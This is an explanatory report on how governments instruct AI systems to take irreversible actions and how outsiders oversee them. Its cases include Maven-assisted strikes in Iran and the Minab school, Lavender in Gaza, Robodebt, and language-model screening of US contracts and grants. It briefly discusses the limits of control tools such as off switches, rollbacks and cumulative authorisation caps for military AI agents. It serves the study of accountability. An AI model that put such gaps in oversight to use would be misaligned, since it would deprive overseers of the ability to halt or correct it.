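# Public oversight of government instructions to AI systems for irreversible actions

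## What is an irreversible government action, and what does oversight involve?

Armed forces, intelligence services and civilian government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose military targets, attack computer networks, cancel benefits and end contracts. An instruction is any direction from an official that sets such a system to work, from a single typed request to a standing rule that runs for years. Officials often give these instructions in secret or with little record. Some of the resulting actions are irreversible, meaning that no later decision can undo their main harm. Public oversight consists of the laws, approvals, records, examinations and publications through which people outside the chain of command can limit what officials order, learn what they ordered and make someone answer for it.

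### From instruction to effect

In a hypothetical case, a staff officer at a US military headquarters asks a target-recommendation system to find the vehicles that left a certain compound overnight and give the commander options for hitting them. Such a system proposes people or places to strike and leaves the formal decision to a human. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, is a real example. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that it scans satellite feeds, turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options. Users can make requests in ordinary language.

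The officer's request passes through seven stages.

| Stage | In the example | Where a check can act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute, a presidential order and the rules of engagement allow strikes on a certain enemy in a certain area | Legislators can narrow the power; government lawyers can advise that the operation falls outside it |
| Instruction | The officer types the request | A rule can restrict who may give it or demand a second signature |
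| AI output | The system returns three vehicles in ranked order, with a weapon for each | Testers can measure its error rate beforehand; an analyst can compare the ranking with the raw imagery |
| Human approval | The commander decides that one strike may go ahead | The commander can refuse, ask for more evidence or pass the case upwards |
| Execution | An aircrew releases the weapon | Crew or commander can abort until the moment of release |
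| Effect | The people in the vehicle die | Investigators can establish who died; commanders can halt similar strikes |
| Record | Logs, meaning records made at the time, hold the request, the output, the approval and the result | An auditor, court or legislative committee can reconstruct events, if the logs exist and the law lets them in |

Every check up to the release of the weapon can save the people in the vehicle. Later checks can only help other people.

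The commander here is the authorising official, the person legally answerable for the instruction and its result, even though someone more junior typed it. A student guide on the website of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military leaders, describes the same process slightly differently, dividing targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution and assessment of the result. Neither legal authority nor record-keeping is a separate phase. That suits a cycle designed to serve the commander, but an outsider needs both to know whether the strike was lawful.

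A decision to stop someone's welfare payments goes through the same seven stages, with a missed payment in place of the weapon.

### What counts as irreversible

Courts already have a test for harm they cannot repair later. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to refrain from an act, such as a deportation, while a case is pending. Under its *Requests for interim measures* (revised 2024), it does so when there is an imminent risk of harm that by its nature would not allow "reparation, restoration or adequate compensation". Restoration means returning to the situation before any harm, and mere hardship does not qualify. Most successful requests concern a threat to life or limb.

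The software engineering paper *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration after an AI system has acted. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, whoever is responsible must be able to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log can meet the first condition and fail the other two. A leaked file fails the third even if backups exist, because outsiders have already received it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also points out that cancelling a software command does not remove data that someone has already copied.

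Death cannot be undone, but a larger group of government acts can be reversed in law and still leave lasting harm. If an agency wrongly cancels a benefit for a year, it can reinstate the claimant and repay every dollar, but the claimant may already have lost a home or gone without medical care. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments stopped, even though New York already repaid in full anyone who won a hearing afterward. The Court reasoned that a wrongful stoppage could take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but the state conceded that it did not keep to those limits. The Court contrasted the welfare claimant with a blacklisted government contractor, who normally has other resources to live on during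 the dispute. Whether ending a payment is irreversible therefore depends on who relies on it.

That makes classification a matter of judgement, which is hard even for ordinary software. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI system's suggestions, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Because there was only one reviewer, who was also a co-author, these figures don't measure accuracy, but they do suggest that ratings depend heavily on assumptions about who can carry out a repair and who may already have seen the result. An agency that rates its own actions has an obvious incentive to choose the lenient assumption. Waghmare and Sufi put any action their rules do not recognise into the most severe class by default, which is a sensible response to that incentive.

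### Four classes of irreversible action

Lethal force is the clearest class of irreversible government action, because paying a family may acknowledge a wrongful death but cannot undo it. It includes strikes proposed by a target-recommendation system and strikes carried out by an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. With an autonomous weapon, the last human approval may come well before anyone knows who the target will be.

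The second class is the destruction of data or systems, for example by attacking a foreign network or deleting the only copy of a domestic record. Backups are only a partial remedy. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate changes that a colleague had made since. Removing a database table that an AI system had added could delete a newer entry, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the system changed it. When a government deletes a record, it may also destroy evidence that an investigator would need.

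The third kind of irreversible action is detaining or removing people. Nobody can give back months spent in a cell, and a person deported into danger may not survive to appeal. Even in less extreme cases, a right to return can be hard to use. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US government told the Supreme Court that "by policy and practice" it helped people return if they won their cases after removal, and the Court relied on this when it held that removal alone is not irreparable injury. The Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government before that court, later corrected the statement, saying that there had been no established procedure and that some people who won had faced significant obstacles to returning. The office still maintained that return, where it happens, cures the harm of removal. A report from NYU School of Law argued that officials kept reassuring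 judges even though they knew of the defects.

The fourth class is mass administrative decisions, which stop benefits, raise debts or withdraw permits for thousands of people at once. An agency could correct almost any one of these decisions, but to correct them all it must find everyone affected, including people who never complained, and the damage grows while it searches.

### Why correcting errors afterwards falls short

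Governments mostly deal with their mistakes afterward, through appeals, refunds, damages and discipline. These work only if the injured person is alive, knows what happened and can get back something close to what was lost. Irreversible actions by definition make that recovery impossible, and secret ones often keep the person from knowing what happened.

*Metis AI* (2026) also makes an economic argument for setting a higher bar before an irreversible act. It draws on Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which ends the holder's chance to wait and see how prices move. Similarly, an official who orders an irreversible act gives up the chance to decide using later evidence. The act's expected benefits must therefore exceed its expected drawbacks by at least the value of keeping the choice open. The argument assumes that the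 official can choose when to act, which is sometimes false. A commander whose troops are under fire suffers irreversible losses by waiting, and US courts have long let officials seize spoiled food before holding a hearing. The case for prior checks is strongest where delay does little harm, as is usually true of decisions about welfare payments.

AI makes late correction harder in several ways, most obviously by speeding up action. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, about 340 a day. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that two standard emergency tools may fail. An off switch requires someone to foresee what should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe earlier state, which an irreversible action may have removed.

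Automation also reduces the number of staff who have to know about an order. When clerks carry out a policy by hand, many people see its results, and outsiders can question them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI-run administration could lose this form of accountability. Complaints also have less effect. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, continued long after complaints would have caused a manual bureaucracy to collapse. Meanwhile, more people may be able to give instructions. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

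The companies involved include an AI supplier, which develops the model or provides access to it, and an integrator, which builds it into a government system. In April 2026 Newsmax described Palantir as Maven's main contractor and Anthropic's Claude as the model behind its language functions, in an arrangement that was already ending. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are spread across so many parties that none has a complete view of the risk. For example, a supplier may know how often its model errs but not what an official asked it to do, and the official may know little about the error rate.

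### One action or thousands

The officer's request in the example leads to one strike, which the commander can judge on its facts. A standing instruction covers many cases. Suppose an agency configures a system to stop payments to anyone whose declared income differs from tax records by more than a set amount. An official approves the rule once, and nobody need look at the cases. If the rule is wrong for one person in a hundred and the agency applies it to 300,000 people, it wrongs 3,000 of them. AI agents make the two kinds of instruction harder to tell apart, because a single typed request can set off a long series of acts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents plan and carry out intermediate steps without a person approving each one.

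Approval of a standing instruction must therefore cover its total effect. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military AI agents, suggests scoring each action from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for transmitting authority to release a weapon. The agent keeps a running total, and once it reaches a limit, a human must authorise any further action. A cumulative cap is a sound idea, but the arithmetic is doubtful, since ten actions scored 0.1 would count as much as one weapons release. The operational commander would also set the limit, though national regulators would set minimum standards for the scoring. If the limit is meant to restrain the commander, someone else needs to control it.

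### Checks before, during and after

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about secret phone-tapping, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished three points at which surveillance can be reviewed: when officials order it, while they carry it out, and after it has ended. This division also fits government instructions to AI systems well.

Before an action, legislators can forbid it, a court can suspend it, and an independent official can demand evidence and refuse consent. A check that comes after a strike or deportation cannot prevent that action's harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore argues that the harder an action's harm is to repair, the more evidence and independent review the action needs beforehand.

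Checks during an action matter most for standing instructions. Someone who watches the results of a benefits rule can stop it after the first hundred errors. Public agencies are often poorly organised for this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They found that compliance teams got involved at set events, such as the start of a project or the use of new data, and that agencies did not generally treat oversight as ongoing after a system was approved. This evidence is thin, since it comes from six interviews in one country.

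Audits, lawsuits and public inquiries take place after the action. In an audit, someone outside the chain of command that gave the instruction examines the records. An audit can lead to punishment or compensation and help prevent a repetition. It also supports the earlier checks, because the people who approve instructions need to learn how previous ones turned out. The European Court found that Russian judges who authorised interceptions never learned the results and had no power to review whether officers had kept to the terms.

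### Confidential and public oversight

The European Court reasoned that because the target of a secret measure cannot challenge it, the procedure itself must provide equivalent protection, preferably through a judge. This is confidential oversight, in which an oversight body, an institution with legal power to examine the government's conduct, sees the evidence in private. The body can read the actual instruction, but citizens have to trust its account of what it found. Public oversight depends on disclosure, the release of information to everyone. It lets journalists and voters judge for themselves, but only from what the government releases or someone leaks. In the Russian case, the applicant complained that even the prosecutors' supervision reports were secret and contained only statistics.

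Four American institutions largely determine what each kind of oversight can reach. The first is classification, a formal decision that releasing certain information would damage national security. Officials mark the material confidential, secret or top secret, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know its contents may read it. A congressional committee or a court may still be able to read a classified instruction, but its members cannot freely repeat what they read.

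Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and illegality from inside government agencies. They can demand their agency's records, and they report to its head and to Congress. They can recommend changes but cannot order a programme to stop. The president can remove the inspectors general of the major departments.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. The agency may withhold properly classified material, and papers that only a contractor holds may be out of reach. Requests can work, but slowly. In a lawsuit under this act, a judge ordered the release of emails behind the government's assurance in the deportation case. The Solicitor General then corrected the assurance, more than three years after the government gave it.

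Congress can also restrict funding. The Constitution forbids the executive to spend from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so Congress can refuse funds for an AI system or forbid spending for a particular purpose. Such a condition binds the agency, unlike an inspector general's recommendation, but Congress can write one only if it knows the programme exists.

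## How have past uses come to light?

A government can announce an operation immediately but not disclose the software used in it for years. In October 2019, President Trump went on television the morning after the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, and described it. The public learned more than six years later, from a journalist's book, that US forces had used Maven in the raid. The delays below therefore run from the action, or from the start of a scheme, to the first public account of what the software did. Five of the seven cases are military and two are civilian.

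### The strikes on Iran

Trump ordered US forces into war with Iran, alongside Israel, on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nobody has publicly identified the officers who set Maven's priorities or typed the requests.

Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Washington Post reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification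 for each strike. If the account is right, an auditor would ask first for records like those drafts, but nobody has published one.

Accounts differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) gives it as the number of targets the United States selected in a day, ten times what it could process before Maven. Other accounts give it as the number struck, and the Post reports a smaller number, "hundreds" of coordinates. None of them separates targets that the software found from targets that planners already had on file. The figure is therefore good evidence of the campaign's pace, but not of how many strikes began with an AI proposal.

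Claude's part in the attack on Iran came out within three days. Reporters were already watching its maker, Anthropic, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products hours before the attack, after a contract dispute. On 3 March, Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that Claude had been used. The next day Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quoted the Journal's list of tasks: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted on 5 March that the Pentagon had still not clarified how it was using the model. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, later confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools".

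The only account given under oath came from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking the court to dismiss the case, and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that xAI's model Grok, working through Maven, had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours.

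Stanley seems to have claimed less. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quote Stanley crediting Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making the operation more efficient. eWeek also points out that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the government wanted to keep the turbines running. The government also argued that the court had no power to review its reasons for dismissal. If the court accepted that argument, there would be no occasion to cross-examine Stanley.

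The lawyers' memorandum does not give dates for the 96 hours either. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 2,000 targets were also among the 1,000 of the first day, or whether Claude and Grok worked on the same ones. The declaration does establish that a second supplier's model was part of the targeting system during the war. This became public up to three and a half months after the strikes.

### The Minab school

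Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports more than 165. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, and Klare reports more than 170, mostly pupils. The United States has not released a count.

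The error began years before anyone used Maven on the site. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall went up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, and by 2018 a soccer pitch and playground markings were visible from above. In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

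Officials told Bloomberg that in the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and Central Command put the Guard's navy high on its list. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. It then went through the usual review. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced from ten people to one, looked at it. The officials did not say who gave the final approval.

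AI's contribution to the Minab strike is still not established. According to the officials, Maven recommended the site based on a record that people had failed to correct. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no reporting shows an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. Maven has had trouble recognising objects, and in early tests it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the known fault at Minab was the site's classification, an error that software can pass along even when it reads images well.

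A more plausible criticism of the software is that people relied on it for a check it was not doing. Officials on the inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so such a check was evidently feasible. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. The contract and the training records might show whether anyone had asked for such a check before February or thought they were paying for it.

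Just Security cites competing reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, the unconnected 2019 note matters less, because someone in authority had reason to doubt the data anyway. Maven's logs and the Pentagon's findings might show whether this happened.

Those findings remain secret. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and by early March a preliminary review had concluded that it probably was. A full investigation started that month. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had held up a related intelligence review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions that month. Hindustan Times'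 *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes, though its report is not binding.

Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff in October that the report on the Iran school strike would not appear before the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Senators had already tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the report came out. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

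Nearly everything known about the cause has therefore come from officials speaking without permission. They told reporters about the outdated intelligence in March, the analyst's note in June and the over-reliance on Maven in September. They also said they were limited in what they could share, so even Bloomberg's account is incomplete, and its sources may have an interest in where the blame falls.

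### The raids on Maduro and Baghdadi

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York. Trump announced the operation the same day, and about six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in it. Nobody has said publicly what the model did. It could have summarised intercepted messages, compared routes or drafted a briefing, and these tasks would influence a decision to attack to very different degrees. The raid killed dozens of people, including 32 Cubans by Cuba's count. The reporting is good evidence that a commercial model was used in a lethal operation, but it doesn't show whether the model affected who died.

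The use of AI in the 2019 Baghdadi raid took far longer to become public. Baghdadi set off an explosive vest as US troops closed in, and children died in the blast. In March 2026, *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, disclosed that US forces had used the Maven Smart System in the operation. Just Security takes this as showing that the military was using AI in targeting by 2019 at the latest.

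Project Maven was publicly known in those years, and Google employees had openly protested against their company's work on it in 2018. Outsiders knew roughly what the programme was for, but not that anyone had used it on a particular night against a particular man. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the current war, whose key details also remain largely hidden even though the software's name is widely reported.

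### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

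The sources said that about two weeks into the war, which began in October 2023, the army gave officers standing, blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Staff had first checked several hundred sampled names by hand and found about 90% of them right. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Just Security cites the case as an example of operators treating a machine's recommendation as if it were a human decision.

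The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army thus acknowledges that a system exists but disputes how officers used it. The accounts of six people with direct experience are substantial evidence, but all six are anonymous and spoke to the same investigation. The army has published neither the sample check nor the order approving the lists, either of which could show who is right. There is also no figure for how many of the 37,000 people Israel attacked or how many deaths resulted from Lavender's errors. The story became public about six months after the army began relying on the lists, while the war was still going on.

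### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, automatically applied arithmetic, not machine learning, to hundreds of thousands of people. It is relevant here because one standing instruction caused the harm. Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the scheme, and cabinet approved it in 2015 on a proposal from Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The automated version started in 2016.

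The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight of unemployment and could raise a debt, unless the person found old payslips to disprove it. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. With automation, the department processed about 20,000 a week.

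The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Most of that money could be returned. The government announced refunds in 2020 and paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. Money could not repair all the harm, and the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

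Only part of Robodebt was secret. Every victim got a letter, and by around the end of 2016 recipients were comparing notes online and newspapers were printing their stories. But the public did not know that the government had reason to think the method unlawful. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled repeatedly that averages could not prove a debt. Decisions at that level were not public, and the department did not appeal to a body that published its rulings.

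In November 2019 a lawsuit forced the government to concede in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. The royal commission then obtained the internal papers. In its July 2023 report, it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which Morrison denies. It also found that the two departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the government, during an inquiry in 2017. The Ombudsman had examined the scheme within its first year but failed to stop it, partly because officials controlled what the Ombudsman saw.

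### Cancelled contracts and grants

In early 2025 the Trump administration gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), its cost-cutting office, a leading role in ending federal contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer placed by DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote a program that sent the opening pages of each contract to a language model and asked whether the department could do without the contract. If the model's answer was yes, it labelled the contract "munchable". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the resulting list of contracts from a source and published its findings in June 2025, less than three months after Lavingia wrote the program.

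The list had more than 2,000 contracts. The model had often misread their value, putting about 1,100 of them at $34 million each when some were worth thousands. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said that staff had reviewed the decisions, and Lavingia agreed that the program made mistakes. The list and the outcomes don't show how many contracts the department would have cancelled without the model, and finding out would require the reviewers' notes.

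The grants case came to light through a lawsuit. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and culture, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and obtained documents and testimony from the people involved. Filings in March 2026 described how two DOGE employees had pasted grant summaries into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each project related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion.

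The government could still reinstate a contract or pay a grant late, but it could not easily reassemble a research team that had dispersed.

### How the channels compare

None of these uses came to light through routine disclosure. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch testified at a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporting and whistleblowers instead of governments, according to Military Times. The military cases here fit that pattern. Official statements followed, mostly confirming or denying what had already been published. The exception is Stanley's declaration, which the government volunteered to support its side of a lawsuit.

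Journalists were the fastest, usually because an insider talked to them, but they seldom get the instruction itself. No one has published a request, setting or order that an official gave to the software in any of the five military cases. In the civilian cases, by contrast, ProPublica had Lavingia's code, the humanities plaintiffs had the question that was put to ChatGPT, and the royal commission had the papers in which officials designed the averaging rule. Outsiders can read these records and judge whether the instruction was reasonable without having to trust an unnamed source.

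The courts and the commission could compel people to hand over documents, but only after someone had started a case or an inquiry. Grant holders and welfare recipients knew they had lost money, lived in the country concerned and could sue. Families in Minab and people on Lavender's list are in a much weaker position. Getting documents this way was also slow. It took nearly a year for the grants, and the commission reported about seven years after automated Robodebt was launched.

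The Australian press was reporting Robodebt's errors almost three years before the government stopped averaging incomes. If the government had acted on those reports then, it would have spared most of the later victims.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than usual. The table includes only uses that have become public, and the Baghdadi case suggests that others from the same years have not. The Iran disclosures also came unusually quickly, partly because the Pentagon was quarrelling publicly with a well-known company.

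| Case | Who gave the instruction | What the system did | What could not be undone | Records | Who revealed the software's part, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran strikes, 2026 | Trump ordered the campaign; the officers who instructed Maven are unnamed | Maven proposed and ranked targets, with Claude and Grok contributing | Deaths | Reported drafts of legal justifications; none published | Press, within 3 days (Claude); government filing in a lawsuit, up to 3½ months (Grok) |
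| Minab school, 2026 | Central Command, under orders for a rapid assault; final approver unnamed | Maven recommended the site from an outdated record; its share of the blame is not established | More than 150 deaths, most of them children | Targeting database, analyst's 2019 note, Pentagon inquiry report; all unpublished | Officials speaking to the press, over about 7 months; no official findings after nearly 9 |
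| Maduro raid, 2026 | Trump ordered the raid; Claude's users are unnamed | Unknown | Dozens of deaths | None public | Press, about 6 weeks |
| Baghdadi raid, 2019 | Trump approved the raid; Maven's users are unnamed | Supported the operation; details scarce | Deaths, including children | None public | Journalist's book, almost 6½ years |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Israeli army, by blanket approval, according to officers | Scored people as suspected militants; the army calls it a database | Deaths, number unknown | Sample check of the list, according to officers; unpublished | Six officers speaking to the press, about 6 months |
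| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Australian cabinet, on a proposal from officials and a minister | Averaged yearly income and raised debts | Suicides and distress; most of the money came back | Legal advice from 2014, unpublished tribunal rulings, cabinet papers | Recipients and press, about 6 months; lawsuit, over 3 years; royal commission, about 7 years |
| US contracts and grants, 2025 | DOGE staff, with agency officials formally responsible | Labelled contracts dispensable and grants as related to diversity | Interrupted research and lost jobs | Program code, list of contracts, questions to ChatGPT, testimony | Leak to the press, under 3 months (contracts); lawsuit, almost a year (grants) |

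## What law governs military and intelligence instructions?

The US officers who instructed Maven during the war with Iran worked under rules of very different strength. The law of armed conflict is the strongest, because it rests on treaties and custom that no president can repeal. Acts of Congress come next. Below them are presidential memoranda, which any president can replace, and then Pentagon directives and doctrine, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Almost every US rule written specifically for military AI is in a presidential memorandum or in Pentagon directives or doctrine.

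### The law of armed conflict

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these rules most fully. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the core of these rules as customary law, which binds every state.

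These rules apply to the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. An officer cannot pass these duties to a target-recommendation system. It is hard to work out what each duty requires of the officer when software has done much of the preparation.

To apply the principle of distinction using a system that scores people on how likely they are to be militants, as Israeli officers said Lavender did, somebody has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but no treaty sets a numerical threshold for doubt. Whoever sets the cut-off makes a legal judgement about everyone above it without examining them individually. Officers who know that about one name in ten is wrong, and adopt the list with no further check, are attacking people whose status they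 have reason to doubt. The Israeli army replies that analysts must examine each target independently, which would largely meet this objection if they did so in practice.

The duty to take precautions was central at Minab. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a school is civilian, and the playground had been visible from above since 2018. The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time. An officer under rocket fire may have only seconds to act, but the staff who prepared the first day's targets in Iran were short of time mainly because their superiors wanted an overwhelming opening assault. The law does not clearly settle how far a pace the attacker chose can excuse skipping a check, and faster software makes the question more pressing.

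Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to turn into a software setting. Software can estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, but no formula can weigh those deaths against a military gain. Suppose a standing instruction allows any strike with up to five expected civilian deaths. Five deaths might be lawful if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, and plainly excessive if it is an empty truck. Someone must therefore still judge what each strike would achieve, and a ceiling on deaths is useful only as an extra limit. Proportionality also applies to each attack separately, so it does not limit total civilian deaths across a campaign in which software has made thousands of strikes possible.

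### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it, and the doctrine of command responsibility extends liability to crimes the commander did not order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty, but US military tribunals applied a version of the doctrine to Japanese generals after the Second World War.

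The doctrine assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, and software cannot commit one. If a system misidentifies a school and everyone on the staff believes the result, the commander may have no crime to answer for. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander personally did something criminal, such as ordering strikes based on a system known to be unreliable. Most war crimes also require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is usually not enough. The competing reports about Minab matter because a commander who trusted an outdated record is in a very different legal position from one who bypassed a warning about it. The state is responsible for an unlawful attack either way, but its responsibility leads to compensation between governments rather than a trial.

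Soldiers must also refuse some orders. In a US court-martial, obedience is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, despite his plea that he was following orders. The test works when soldiers can see unarmed people in front of them. A person reviewing Maven's output sees coordinates, a proposed weapon and perhaps a drafted legal justification, and a mistake in any of these would not look manifestly unlawful. Automation also replaces some of the people who might have refused with software that has no legal duty to refuse unlawful orders.

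### Acts of Congress

Covert actions are secret operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. By statute, the president must approve each one in a signed, written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a statute, but it can cover a long programme with many targets and need not describe any software. A separate executive order bans assassination. Successive administrations have read the ban as allowing them to kill lawful targets in an armed conflict or in self-defence, so it rarely prevents a strike.

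Congress has a separate policy for nuclear weapons. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, that year's US defence policy law, it declared that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and options on which the president bases that decision.

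### NSM-25 and NSPM-11

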